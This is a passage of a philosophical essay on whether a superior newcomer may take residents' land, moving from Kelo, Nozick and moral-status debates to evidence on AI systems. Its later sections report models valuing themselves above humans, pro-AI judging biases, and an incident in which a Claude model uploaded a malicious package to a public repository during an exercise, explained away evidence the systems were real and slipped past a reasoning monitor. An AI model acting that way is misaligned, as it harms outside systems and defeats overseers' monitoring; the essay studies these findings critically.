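The American constitution lets governments take private property for "public use" if they pay just compensation. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that economic development under a carefully considered plan counts as public use, even if private companies will occupy much of the land. It also refused to require reasonable certainty that the promised benefits would arrive, and left the city to judge whether they were likely.

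This ruling supports the better-use principle less than people often suppose. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a government may not take one private party's property solely to give it to another, even with compensation. The owners had asked what would stop a city from transferring land to someone who would use it more productively and so pay more tax. Stevens answered that such a transfer, outside an integrated plan, would raise suspicion of a private purpose, but that the Court could deal with that case if it arose. The Court therefore did not decide whether more productive use alone would justify a transfer, even by a government.

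Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought the majority's limits on takings wouldn't work, because almost any new use of land benefits the public somehow. "The specter of condemnation hangs over all property," she wrote, and nothing would prevent a state from replacing a Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton, or a farm with a factory. She expected people with political influence to benefit. She also stressed that the owners were not holding out for more money. They had no objection to new development nearby, but they denied that the city could take their homes for other private owners who might use the land more productively. Their refusal is close to the one in version D.

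In a separate dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that "no compensation is possible for the subjective value of these lands" to the people who lose them, or for the indignity of being uprooted. He expected the losses to fall mainly on poor communities, which are less likely to put land to its most profitable use and less able to defend it politically. He noted that more than 97 per cent of the people forced out by an earlier slum-clearance project in Washington were black.

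The development didn't happen as planned. *New London approves Fort Trumbull apartment, garage projects*, in the local newspaper The Day, reports that several parcels had been vacant for almost 20 years when a developer bought 6.28 acres from the city for $500,001. Pfizer left, and according to The Day's *Fort Trumbull developers see opportunity in New London*, the submarine builder Electric Boat now occupies its former headquarters. RCDA's *Parcel 3B* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the city had opened a community centre on part of the site, with an eight-lane swimming pool and an indoor track. The centre cost $40 million and is on the street where Kelo's pink cottage stood, according to The Day's *With Fort Trumbull development planned out, what happens to the RCDA?*.

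The long vacancy supports Quiggin, who accepted the principle behind the ruling but doubted the city's forecast. It doesn't refute the better-use principle, which applies only where the new use really is better. But New London had consultants, state reviews and six alternative plans, and it still got its forecast badly wrong, which is a reason to distrust newcomers who have only their own figures. A public swimming pool would probably satisfy even Thomas, who would have allowed the city to take land if the public then had a legal right to use it.

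### What a shared government adds

New London's owners lost, but they had protections that the valley's residents lack. The city had to defend its plan before judges who had nothing to gain from it, and the trial court initially barred it from taking 11 of the 15 properties. The constitution required the city to compensate the owners, whether or not it thought it owed them anything. The owners could also vote, and the Supreme Court said states could adopt stricter rules. California already allowed cities to take land for economic development only in blighted areas.

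A shared government can also make compulsory purchase more reciprocal. A family that loses a field to a railway may use the railway, and may benefit next year when the government takes someone else's field for a reservoir. Taxes spread the cost of compensation over everyone who gains. People who adopt the rule before they know whose land will be in the way can accept it as a remedy for hold-outs, even though it might one day be used against them. Individual owners still have no veto, but they have some part in making the rule that allows their land to be taken.

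A newcomer from outside can't provide this by paying well. If it sets the price, it is both the buyer and the court, and the residents can't appeal, vote it out or make it keep its promises. The valley case assumes that the newcomer is fair, so it would probably choose a good price, but the residents have never authorized it to choose one for them.

The newcomers might propose forming a common government with the residents and letting it decide. This could be a good idea, especially if the government protects minorities and the newcomers agree to obey it when they lose. But in the dispersed version, the newcomers outnumber the residents 4,000 to 100, so a legislature that decides by simple majority could immediately vote to take the valley. Residents who refused to sell would have much the same reasons to refuse to join.

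## Whether a superior being has a stronger claim

So far the newcomers have been people. A utilitarian counted a point of well-being the same in either group, a contractualist gave similar reasons the same importance, and side constraints protected the residents from other human beings. But a newcomer far superior to any human could claim that it matters more than the residents do, and that their refusal therefore can't keep it out of the valley.

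### Four kinds of superiority

A newcomer can be superior in at least four ways. It may produce more from the land, or it may reason better, which includes judging fairly and predicting correctly. It may gain more well-being from the same resources. Or it may have higher *moral status*, meaning that it matters more for its own sake.

None of these implies the next. A farmer with better seed can outproduce a wiser neighbour. A brilliant reasoner may enjoy a good dinner less than a fool does. If a girl enjoys the seaside far more than her gloomy brother does, their parents may have a reason to take her there more often, but she doesn't matter more than he does.

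The colonial argument claimed at most that Europeans produced more and reasoned better. Locke thought English farming fed and housed people better, but he didn't claim that a bushel of grain did more good to an Englishman than to a Native American. Some Europeans, including Kant for years, did rank peoples. But a colonizer who believed that the residents counted for less would have had little need to show that he could grow more food.

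In the valley case, each newcomer gains 40 points, with no explanation of how. If extra goods do less and less for people who already have plenty, ordinary settlers could probably never gain that much from a valley. A *super-beneficiary*, a being that gains far more well-being from a given resource than a human does, easily could, so the figures fit such a being better than any settler in history.

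### Animals and the utility monster

People already treat themselves as superior to animals, so Nozick used animals to test his side constraints. In *Constraints and Animals*, a section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagined someone who feels like snapping his fingers to music but knows that this will somehow kill 10,000 contented, unowned cows. If snapping them would be wrong, animals count for something.

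Nozick then considered a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, we should maximize the happiness of all living beings, subject to strict side constraints on what we may do to humans. We may sacrifice an animal whenever other animals or people gain more than it loses, but we may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of an animal or another person. An animal's pain counts as much as a human's, so animals rank lower only because no constraint protects them.

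Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, warns against taking this position as Nozick's settled view. Nozick called it too minimal, and thought that Americans should not eat animals for the extra pleasure it gives them. He worried that if people always gained more from using an animal than the animal lost, the position would allow them to sacrifice animals almost without limit.

Utilitarianism seems to require us to sacrifice even ourselves to Nozick's *utility monster*, which gains far more from everything than others do. This puts people in the animals' place. Suppose the monster is a single newcomer who would gain 4,000 points from the valley. The total would rise by 3,400, as in version A. Ordinary newcomers would probably gain less from a second valley than from the first, but the monster would gain just as much, so its case for taking the second would be equally good.

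The monster also reverses the utilitarian argument for sharing the harvest. If a sack of grain does more for the monster than for a resident at 4 points, a utilitarian has a reason to let the monster keep it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit replied that the monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than ours, and that we can't imagine such a life even dimly. Our horror at the example may therefore be poor evidence against utilitarianism. But utilitarianism would also justify emptying the valley for a being that gained only seven times what the residents lost, and such a being isn't so hard to imagine.

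A utility monster doesn't need higher moral status, because its gain outweighs everyone else's losses even when each unit of its welfare counts the same as theirs. An absolute side constraint would stop it, just as it would stop any other newcomer. But a constraint that gives way at a set ratio of gain to loss would not stop a monster whose gain is large enough, whatever the ratio.

### Nozick's three levels

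Nozick next asked whether beings from another galaxy could stand to us as people usually think we stand to animals. He described a scale with three levels.

| Status | For whose benefit may others sacrifice a being with this status? |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's |
| 2 | Only beings higher on the scale |
| 3 | Beings at the same level or higher |

People usually assume that animals have status 3 and humans have status 1. Nozick suggested that we might have status 2 instead. If so, the residents would have full protection against human newcomers but could lose the valley to a superior being.

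Nozick imagined visitors who go through all our stages of moral development as children. They claim to continue through fourteen more, which they can't explain to us because we are too primitive. They say they can see, now that they are mature, that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being, or at least to preserve their higher capacities. Nozick didn't accept their word for it, pointing out that a series of stages can get worse after a certain point, and that nobody recommends senility just because people must go through other stages to reach it.

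A defender of side constraints can't dismiss the superior being as science fiction. As far as we know, nobody has ever met one, so the theory that nobody may sacrifice people and the theory that only superior beings may do so agree about every case people have actually faced. Both condemn enslaving people and driving them off their land, so even certainty that those acts were wrong doesn't favor either theory. The defender needs some other reason to think that the constraint also binds a superior newcomer.

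That reason would have to come from whatever feature of people limits how others may treat them. Nozick doubted that this feature was intelligence, and asked whether, if it were, more intelligent beings would have the right not to limit themselves in dealing with us. He proposed instead that it was the ability to form an overall picture of the life one wants and to act on it. He conjectured that this ability matters because it lets people give their lives meaning, but admitted that he hadn't worked out why meaning should constrain others. Milburn traces the idea into Nozick's later work, where Nozick remarked that being a tasty meal for aliens wouldn't give our lives meaning.

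If Nozick was right about this ability, the residents have a good reply. They planned their lives in the valley before the newcomer arrived, and they still can, however much better it plans. But the newcomer could answer that its greater ability gives it a higher status.

### Could anything outrank a person?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that greater abilities could give a being higher moral status than ours. He was writing about people who might use genetic or cybernetic technology to raise their abilities far above ours. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out Buchanan's argument before disputing it. On the account Buchanan favours, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, and can hold others accountable and be held accountable by them. This is a threshold, so people who reason well don't count for more than people who reason badly, as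 long as both can do it at all. It is a bit like the voting age, since a 60-year-old doesn't get more votes than a 20-year-old. Raising the ability further would therefore give us "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with higher status.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, notes that few people think human beings are strictly inviolable. Most would allow killing one innocent person if it were the only way to save enough others, and he supposes that "enough" means about 1,000. He then imagines *supra-persons*, whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He thinks it might be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

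This is weaker support for higher status than it first appears. McMahan also stipulates that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so each of them loses more by dying. That alone could explain why saving fewer of them would be enough to justify killing one of us. Even if the numbers do reflect status, they don't support a newcomer's claim to land, because permission to kill one of us only to save 900 of its own kind falls far short of permission to evict us for a better harvest.

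McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about abilities we already have, but points out that human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from combinations of simpler abilities found in animals, so further enhancement might produce something equally new. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that many people wrongly believe humans have, or might directly experience other beings' mental states while reflecting on them. He concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but he finds the idea of a single threshold, with all of us safely above it, "too congenial to be true". His warning about bias is fair, though a second threshold would be just as congenial to anyone above it.

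Agar goes further and thinks that higher statuses probably exist. He distinguishes a *strong threshold*, above which no improvement affects status, from a *weak threshold*, above which moderate improvements don't affect it but large ones might. A language school uses a weak threshold when it puts students of somewhat different ability in the same intermediate Spanish class but sends much better ones to the advanced class. Human equality is compatible with either kind. Agar then argues by induction from the three levels we already recognize, which are those of rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. Since practical reasoning can improve without limit, he thinks our level is unlikely to be the highest.

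Three examples are weak evidence, especially since one of them is a rock. Agar also has to explain why nobody can describe the next level. He says that anyone who understood the reasoning that defines it could do that reasoning, and so would already belong there. He concludes that we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

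But mathematicians can offer a proof, and people can check many of their other results. If a newcomer told the residents that they counted for less, for reasons beyond their understanding, they would have no way to check. The newcomer's claim resembles Gauthier's excuse that settlers didn't need the native inhabitants' consent because the inhabitants couldn't have understood what was on offer. Even a sincere newcomer could be mistaken about its own importance.

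It isn't obvious what wiser beings would conclude. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) supposes that advanced and moral aliens would regard all moral agents as equals and refuse to experiment on us, while Agar expects them to find a difference in status. If their reasoning is beyond us, we have little basis for either prediction.

### What higher status would permit

Agar also asks what higher beings could do to us if they did outrank us. Most people accept that an emergency can justify sacrificing a few people to save many, such as sacrificing some power-plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. They don't accept sacrificing people just to gain a large benefit, which is why medical researchers may not kill their subjects even to find a cure. Agar calls the chance of such a benefit a *supreme opportunity*. The valley is a supreme opportunity for the newcomers,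 since they are at 10 and in no danger.

Agar offers two explanations of why people may not sacrifice one another for benefits. One is that people are capable of practical reason, which they would still be if higher beings arrived. The other is that people have the highest status of anyone involved, a position they would then lose. Agar prefers the second because we already sacrifice beings below us for our own benefit, as when we experiment on monkeys. He also mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will eventually use all matter and energy for thinking, which would include the valley and the residents' bodies.

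If Agar is right, higher status could justify dispossession. But his evidence is how people treat animals, and much of that treatment may be wrong. A defender of side constraints can choose the explanation based on practical reason, which fits our beliefs about people equally well. Agar himself concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating higher beings, not that we should make way for them.

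Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees that such beings may be possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. Agar assumes that these beings would treat us only as morality permits, yet he bases his prediction of our fate on how people treat monkeys, which is often wrong. If morality requires higher beings to compensate lower ones, we might end up no worse off. This suggests that even a newcomer to the valley with higher status might have to pay, as in version B, rather than act as it does in version A.

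Douglas adds that the good lives of higher beings could outweigh our losses. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only animals. Creating people would harm the animals, but it isn't clear that it would be wrong. In an earlier paper, *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he also argues that ordinary people could lose some of their immunity to permissible harm without making the overall distribution of that immunity worse. These arguments concern whether to create higher beings, and they don't show that such beings, once they exist, may take whatever improves their lives. Similarly, a good reason to have a child doesn't give the child a right to the neighbours' house.

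### Kagan's graded view

In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that moral status depends on psychological capacities and comes in degrees. On his view, the same amount of well-being matters more in a being of higher status. Rights also vary in strength, so less good is needed to override an animal's right than a person's. This avoids a sharp division between utilitarianism for animals and Kantianism for people, but it also means that a being with capacities far above ours could have a higher moral status than we do.

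In the version of the valley case where the newcomers would gain only 5 points each, a utilitarian would not let them take the valley, because their total gain of 500 is less than the loss of 600. If their higher status makes each of their points count double, the gain is worth 1,000 and outweighs the loss, even though total well-being falls. Higher status can therefore help a being that gains very little, whereas a utility monster needs large gains.

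Weaker rights could have a similar effect. Suppose humans may override one another's rights only if the gain is at least 100 times the loss, but a being of higher status may do so if the gain is at least 5 times the loss. Version A, where the gain is about 6.7 times the loss, would then be permissible for the higher being but still wrong for human newcomers. I made up both thresholds, and it is hard to see how anyone would discover the right ones.

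Kagan's view also raises the awkward question of whether people with greater capacities have higher status. He suggests that in practice we should recognize only a few broad levels of status, so that ordinary differences between people don't affect it. This protects human equality, but it wouldn't prevent a vastly superior newcomer from having a higher status than ours.

The residents could avoid the problem by denying that status comes in levels. On that view, a being's interests count the same whatever its abilities. A superior newcomer may still have larger interests, as a utility monster does, but it has no further advantage. The view also implies that humans don't outrank animals, which many people who want to be safe from higher beings are unwilling to accept.

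### Williams on loyalty to human beings

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) defended favouring human beings without claiming that they rank higher on any scale. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains that Williams rejected the idea of a cosmic point of view from which some beings are more important. On his view, our ethics comes from us, so it is unsurprising that human beings matter more to us. We could try to justify this by pointing to language or culture, but we value those largely because they are ours, and nothing suggests that they are "being cheered on by the universe".

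Williams then imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and better informed than we are. They conclude that things would go better without our prejudices, or even without us. In one version, they would painlessly remove those prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams doubted that someone who values only general qualities such as intelligence could find a reason to resist them. He thought the rest of us could appeal to "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", and compared humanity to an ethnic or cultural group that another group wants to dominate or absorb. He said that "Which side are you on?" is the only question left to ask at this point.

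Peter Singer answered in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people in many wars and ethnic conflicts have asked this question to silence anyone who doubts that their side is right. He thought we should be on the side that does what is right. He would reject loyalty to the species if wise and impartial judges were correct that removing humanity was the only way to prevent far greater injustice and misery, though he found that possibility far-fetched.

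The two also disagreed about impartiality. Williams argued that an observer who took on all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer objected that such an observer would also take on the world's pleasures. Grau replies that the pleasures might be little consolation to a sane person who felt all that pain. But the aliens could judge us fairly without feeling everyone's pain, just as a good judge doesn't have to feel a victim's injuries.

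Julian Savulescu, another of Williams's critics, argues that species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He says we probably wouldn't care if we learned that half the population was made of silicon. Grau answers that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which would still cover our silicon neighbours. Grau's reply seems right, but it makes the boundary of loyalty less clear. Whether a superior newcomer came to seem like one of us might depend on whether it had lived among us for generations.

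### Permission to take and permission to resist

Loyalty could make it permissible for the residents to resist, or it could make it wrong for the newcomers to take the valley. Often, resisting an act is permissible only if the act is wrong. A householder, for example, may fight off a burglar but not a bailiff with a valid court order. But it can also be permissible to resist an act that is not wrong. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), held that a condemned man may resist his executioners even when the sovereign has the right to put him to death.

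On its own, loyalty seems to support only the permission to resist. It gives the residents a reason to protect their own people, but the newcomers aren't part of that group. Milburn reports that Nozick once suggested that members of any species may give their fellows more weight than a neutral view would. If so, the newcomers may favour one another too. Both sides would then have a reason to fight for the valley, and the stronger would probably get it, as in Hume's case of creatures too weak to resist us.

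Williams could reply that there is no neutral verdict, and that we judge the newcomers by human ethics, by which they act wrongly. This reply is consistent, but it gives newcomers who judge by their own standard no reason to stay out. A side constraint based on the residents' ability to lead their own lives is meant to give every rational being such a reason. If it does, the residents are defending themselves against a wrong and don't need to appeal to loyalty.

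The comparison with a threatened cultural group may rely on a constraint of this kind. We usually sympathize with such a group because we think outsiders have no right to dominate it. But if a government stops a village from forcing girls into marriage, the villagers' loyalty to their customs doesn't give them much of a case for resisting.

Loyalty matters more if the newcomers are permitted to take the valley. We wouldn't expect the residents to help them move in. Similarly, many people who think a conscription lottery is fair would not blame a mother for hiding her son from it, but they would blame her for shooting the recruiting officer. The residents would perhaps be justified in refusing to leave, hiding the keys to the bridges or asking other valleys for help. It is much harder to believe that they would be justified in killing newcomers who were doing nothing wrong.

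Nozick asked whether a person may sacrifice one of his fellows for the benefit of higher beings. Someone who knows a path into the valley might face a similar choice about whether to show it to the newcomers. Williams would expect loyalty to stop him, while Singer would want to know whether the newcomers were right. If they were like Nozick's visitors, they couldn't explain to him why they were right, so if he helped evict the residents, he would be relying on the newcomers' word alone.

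## How far AI systems fit the assumptions

The valley case assumes a newcomer that gets more from the land by a standard the residents could accept, judges this without bias and is in no greater need than they are. It leaves open who receives the gain. The residents had no way to check what a superior newcomer told them. People are better placed with AI systems, because researchers can measure what the systems produce and test how fairly they judge.

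### Tasks and resources

AI systems now do many skilled tasks as well as experts, and far more cheaply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring fields much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to write its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.33. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. The researchers ran the full set only once, so a second run might give a slightly different score.

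This result shows that the system performs a task very well. To show that it uses a resource better, we would need to hold the resource fixed and compare everything each user gets from it. If the resource is money, the system wins easily, since $2.33 buys only a few minutes of an expert's time. But the experts had already chosen the questions. Chandra and colleagues found in their experience that current agents are poor at switching to a more tractable question when the first proves too hard, and that the problems agents propose focus on details physicists find uninteresting. The researchers couldn't quantify this and accept that others may have found otherwise. In mathematics, where people wrote down many of the important questions long ago, AI agents have solved some famous ones, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

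Storm forecasting allows a fairer comparison of how well two parties use the same thing, because forecasters and AI models start from much the same observations. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's model made three-day forecasts of storms from 2023 and 2024 that were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. It works with data about a hundredth as fine as traditional models need, and produces a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialized chip. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports that up to 6 September the model beat the U.S. National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30 per cent at five days, and was about level with them on storm strength.

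However, people want forecasts to be consistent as well as accurate. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii, the model's predictions were more accurate on average than the official ones but changed far more from one forecast to the next. The center gives up some accuracy for consistency because officials have to decide whether to evacuate people. A standard based only on average error would leave out the value of consistency, much as Locke's price per acre left out what the land was worth to its inhabitants.

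Weather data also differs from a valley because one forecaster can use it without leaving less for anyone else. The center has used the model in its official forecasts since last year (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Nobody had to give up the observations for the model to make better use of them. Land, electricity and computer chips are more like the valley, because what one user takes is no longer available to others.

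The third result is about how much of a gain at one task reaches the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone.

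| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These developers would appear seventeen times better at using their time if productivity were measured in lines of code, but 30 per cent better if it were measured in releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not.

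Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For illustration, suppose that code *X* and human effort *H* count equally and both start at 1. Output is then

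*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

which also starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21 per cent. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent, because people still have to check it and decide what to release.

If the valley's newcomers were like these tools, they might plough seventeen times as fast and still harvest only 30 per cent more. They would also depend on the residents to bring in the harvest, so evicting the residents could wipe out the gain. This may change as AI systems take over the later stages of the work. The study doesn't show whether people ignored the new apps because the apps were poor or because good ones take time to find, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

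AI systems therefore fit the first assumption well for many tasks, but less clearly for resources. None of these studies compares what an AI system gets from an acre or a megawatt with what the current users of that land or power get from it. The studies also don't count what those users would lose by giving it up, though the standard in the valley case requires this.

### A taste for AI-written text

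A newcomer that judges its own claim has to be impartial between its own side and the residents. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran a related test, asking five language models to choose between products, scientific papers and films. Each item had one description by a person and another by a model. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and gave some of the pairs to human raters, who didn't know who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the AI-written description.

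| Item | Written by GPT-4: models chose it | Written by GPT-4: people chose it | Written by GPT-3.5: models chose it | Written by GPT-3.5: people chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Film | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If the AI-written descriptions were simply better, people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. Laurito and colleagues infer that models are probably biased towards text written by models, which could put people at a disadvantage when AI systems choose whom to trade with. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) add in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human descriptions weren't a weak comparison, since sellers often hire professionals to write them and researchers work hard on their abstracts.

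The evidence comes from only 13 human raters and from models that are now several generations old. The inference also assumes that human taste is neutral. If people are biased towards human prose, that bias explains part of the gap.

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the models' choices to find out whether each model preferred its own writing to that of other models. The estimated difference was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points. So the models seem to share a preference for AI-written text in general. Adding other models to a panel may therefore fail to correct one model's bias, because all of them may share it.

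The preference may be narrower in some tasks. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models screening job applicants favoured résumés they had written over equivalent ones by people or other models. When judges see a text's supposed author, they often favour humans instead. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose the AI-written passage 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, and 61.5 per cent when researchers labelled it as human. The 13 AI models in the experiment also favoured the human label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an earlier study in which AI judges ranked expert authors first, then other humans, then AI models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that changing only the author named in a filename can shift a model's verdict, though in no clear direction.

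A model can thus favour AI because of its style while also favouring humans when they are labelled as human. Developers could remove one bias without changing the other, and a model that defended humans whenever someone mentioned them might still choose against them when nobody did.

Two other biases would matter more in the valley than a preference for a certain style of prose. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared versions of the same résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models preferred the other versions to the sceptical one, even though the sceptic wrote constructively about checking AI's work and keeping people in charge. Differences in qualifications still mattered more than attitudes to AI, but a judge with this bias might mark the residents down for doubting the newcomers.

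The other bias concerns how much AI is worth. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries for 495 pairs of jobs, one related to AI and one not, matched by occupation, industry and place. The AI jobs actually paid 2.7 per cent more. When the researchers changed only the job title to the AI-related one, the models raised their estimates by 10.2 per cent.

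An error of this size wouldn't change the result in the valley case, where the gain is more than six times the loss, but it could in a closer case. If the newcomers would gain 560 points and the residents would lose 600, a judge who overestimated the gain by 10 per cent would put it at 616 and wrongly find in the newcomers' favour.

### Weighing human and AI interests

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues also studied how models trade one interest against another. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they asked models directly which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then looked for numerical values, or *utilities*, that would reproduce the choices. If a model is equally likely to choose saving one person or preserving ten AI systems, its implied exchange rate is ten AI systems to one person. The researchers found that more capable models chose more coherently, and reported cases in which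 models valued themselves above humans.

Such exchange rates would be useful to the residents if they predicted what a model would do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) confirmed that the choices are orderly. For seven newer models, a single ranking predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing. But it also found a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the setting in which a model works changes how it ranks countries. If the setting also changes its exchange rates, a rate measured in one setting may be a poor predictor of how the model would treat people in another.

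A newcomer also has to estimate what the residents would lose. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, $20 should make up for having the second instead of the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this respect for any single set of values to summarize them. A well-meaning newcomer with this fault could put the residents' loss at 600 or 900 depending on how it framed the question.

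Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, cast 12 older models as androids and gave them dilemmas. Asked to choose between an android and a human life, every model saved the human at least 94 per cent of the time. But when they could get information vital to human safety only by killing another android, 7 of the 12 usually refused. GPT-4.1 put humans first every time in the first case but 5 per cent of the time in the second.

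Li and colleagues take this to show that the models' reasoning depends heavily on context. It could also reflect an objection to killing as a means, which a defender of side constraints would share. We can't tell which without an otherwise identical case with a human victim. If a model refused just as often to shoot a person for the same information, its refusal to shoot the android would not be evidence of partiality towards its own kind.

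### Evidence that gets in the way

A judge can be biased without favouring humans or AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the models connected. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

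The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's investigators took the outputs it had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly but mostly failed to do so while pursuing its task.

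The investigators replayed runs from just before the model committed to the upload, this time with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading, and in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

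Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*. It found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks, so this isn't self-love in Locke's sense, but the effect is similar to what he feared when people judge their own cases. A newcomer with this fault might assess another group's claim to a valley fairly at first, then explain away every sign that people lived there once it had started to clear the ground.

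Reading the model's reasons would not be a reliable safeguard either. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results apply to real situations, and found no single cause for the bias.

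### A test of impartiality

These experiments suggest a way to test a judge that has to decide between humans and AI. Researchers could describe a dispute over a resource, keep the gains and losses fixed, and change one other feature at a time to see whether the verdict changes.

| What the researchers change | What a different verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or a model wrote up the newcomer's case | A preference for one style of writing |
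| Which author's name appears on the same text | A response to labels |
| Which side is human and which is AI | Partiality towards one kind of party |
| Whether the judge is already working for the newcomer | Commitment to its own task |
| Which side's case comes first | A habit unrelated to the merits |

The last of these matters because a judge can be impartial between humans and AI and still be unfit to decide who keeps the valley. In one run that Żatuchin examined, a model chose the first description 92 per cent of the time.

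If AI systems have no well-being, a judge should treat a loss to a person differently from an apparent loss to an AI system, so a verdict that changed when the human and AI sides were exchanged wouldn't show bias. To avoid this, the researchers would need to stipulate that both sides can fare equally well or badly, or make each side act for human owners who bear the gains and losses. Either way, the test would show whether a judge applies an assumption about moral status evenly, but not whether the assumption is right.

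A judge could also pass a test of impartiality and still be partial in actual use. Anthropic had no warning of the Mythos 5 incident from its testing before release, and it describes building tests that represent a model's behaviour in actual use as an open research problem. A good test would therefore include long tasks in which the fair answer stops the judge from finishing what it has started. On the published evidence, no AI system has shown the impartiality that the valley case assumes. Most people haven't shown it either, but they seldom cite their own impartiality as a reason for others to give up their homes.

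### Who receives the gain

In the valley case, each newcomer rises from 10 points to 50. An AI system can gain in this way only if its life can go well or badly for it. If not, it never had 10 points, and any gain from its work goes to somebody else.

AI companies disagree about whether their systems have moral status. Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models do. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also considers it very dangerous to protect their welfare, because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. This argument is a reason to be careful about what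 we teach models, but it isn't evidence about whether they can suffer, so someone could accept it and still share Anthropic's uncertainty.

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They concluded that no AI system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features. Their method assumes that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers and biologists deny. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious or have morally important goals and plans. They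 did not claim that any system already had moral status.

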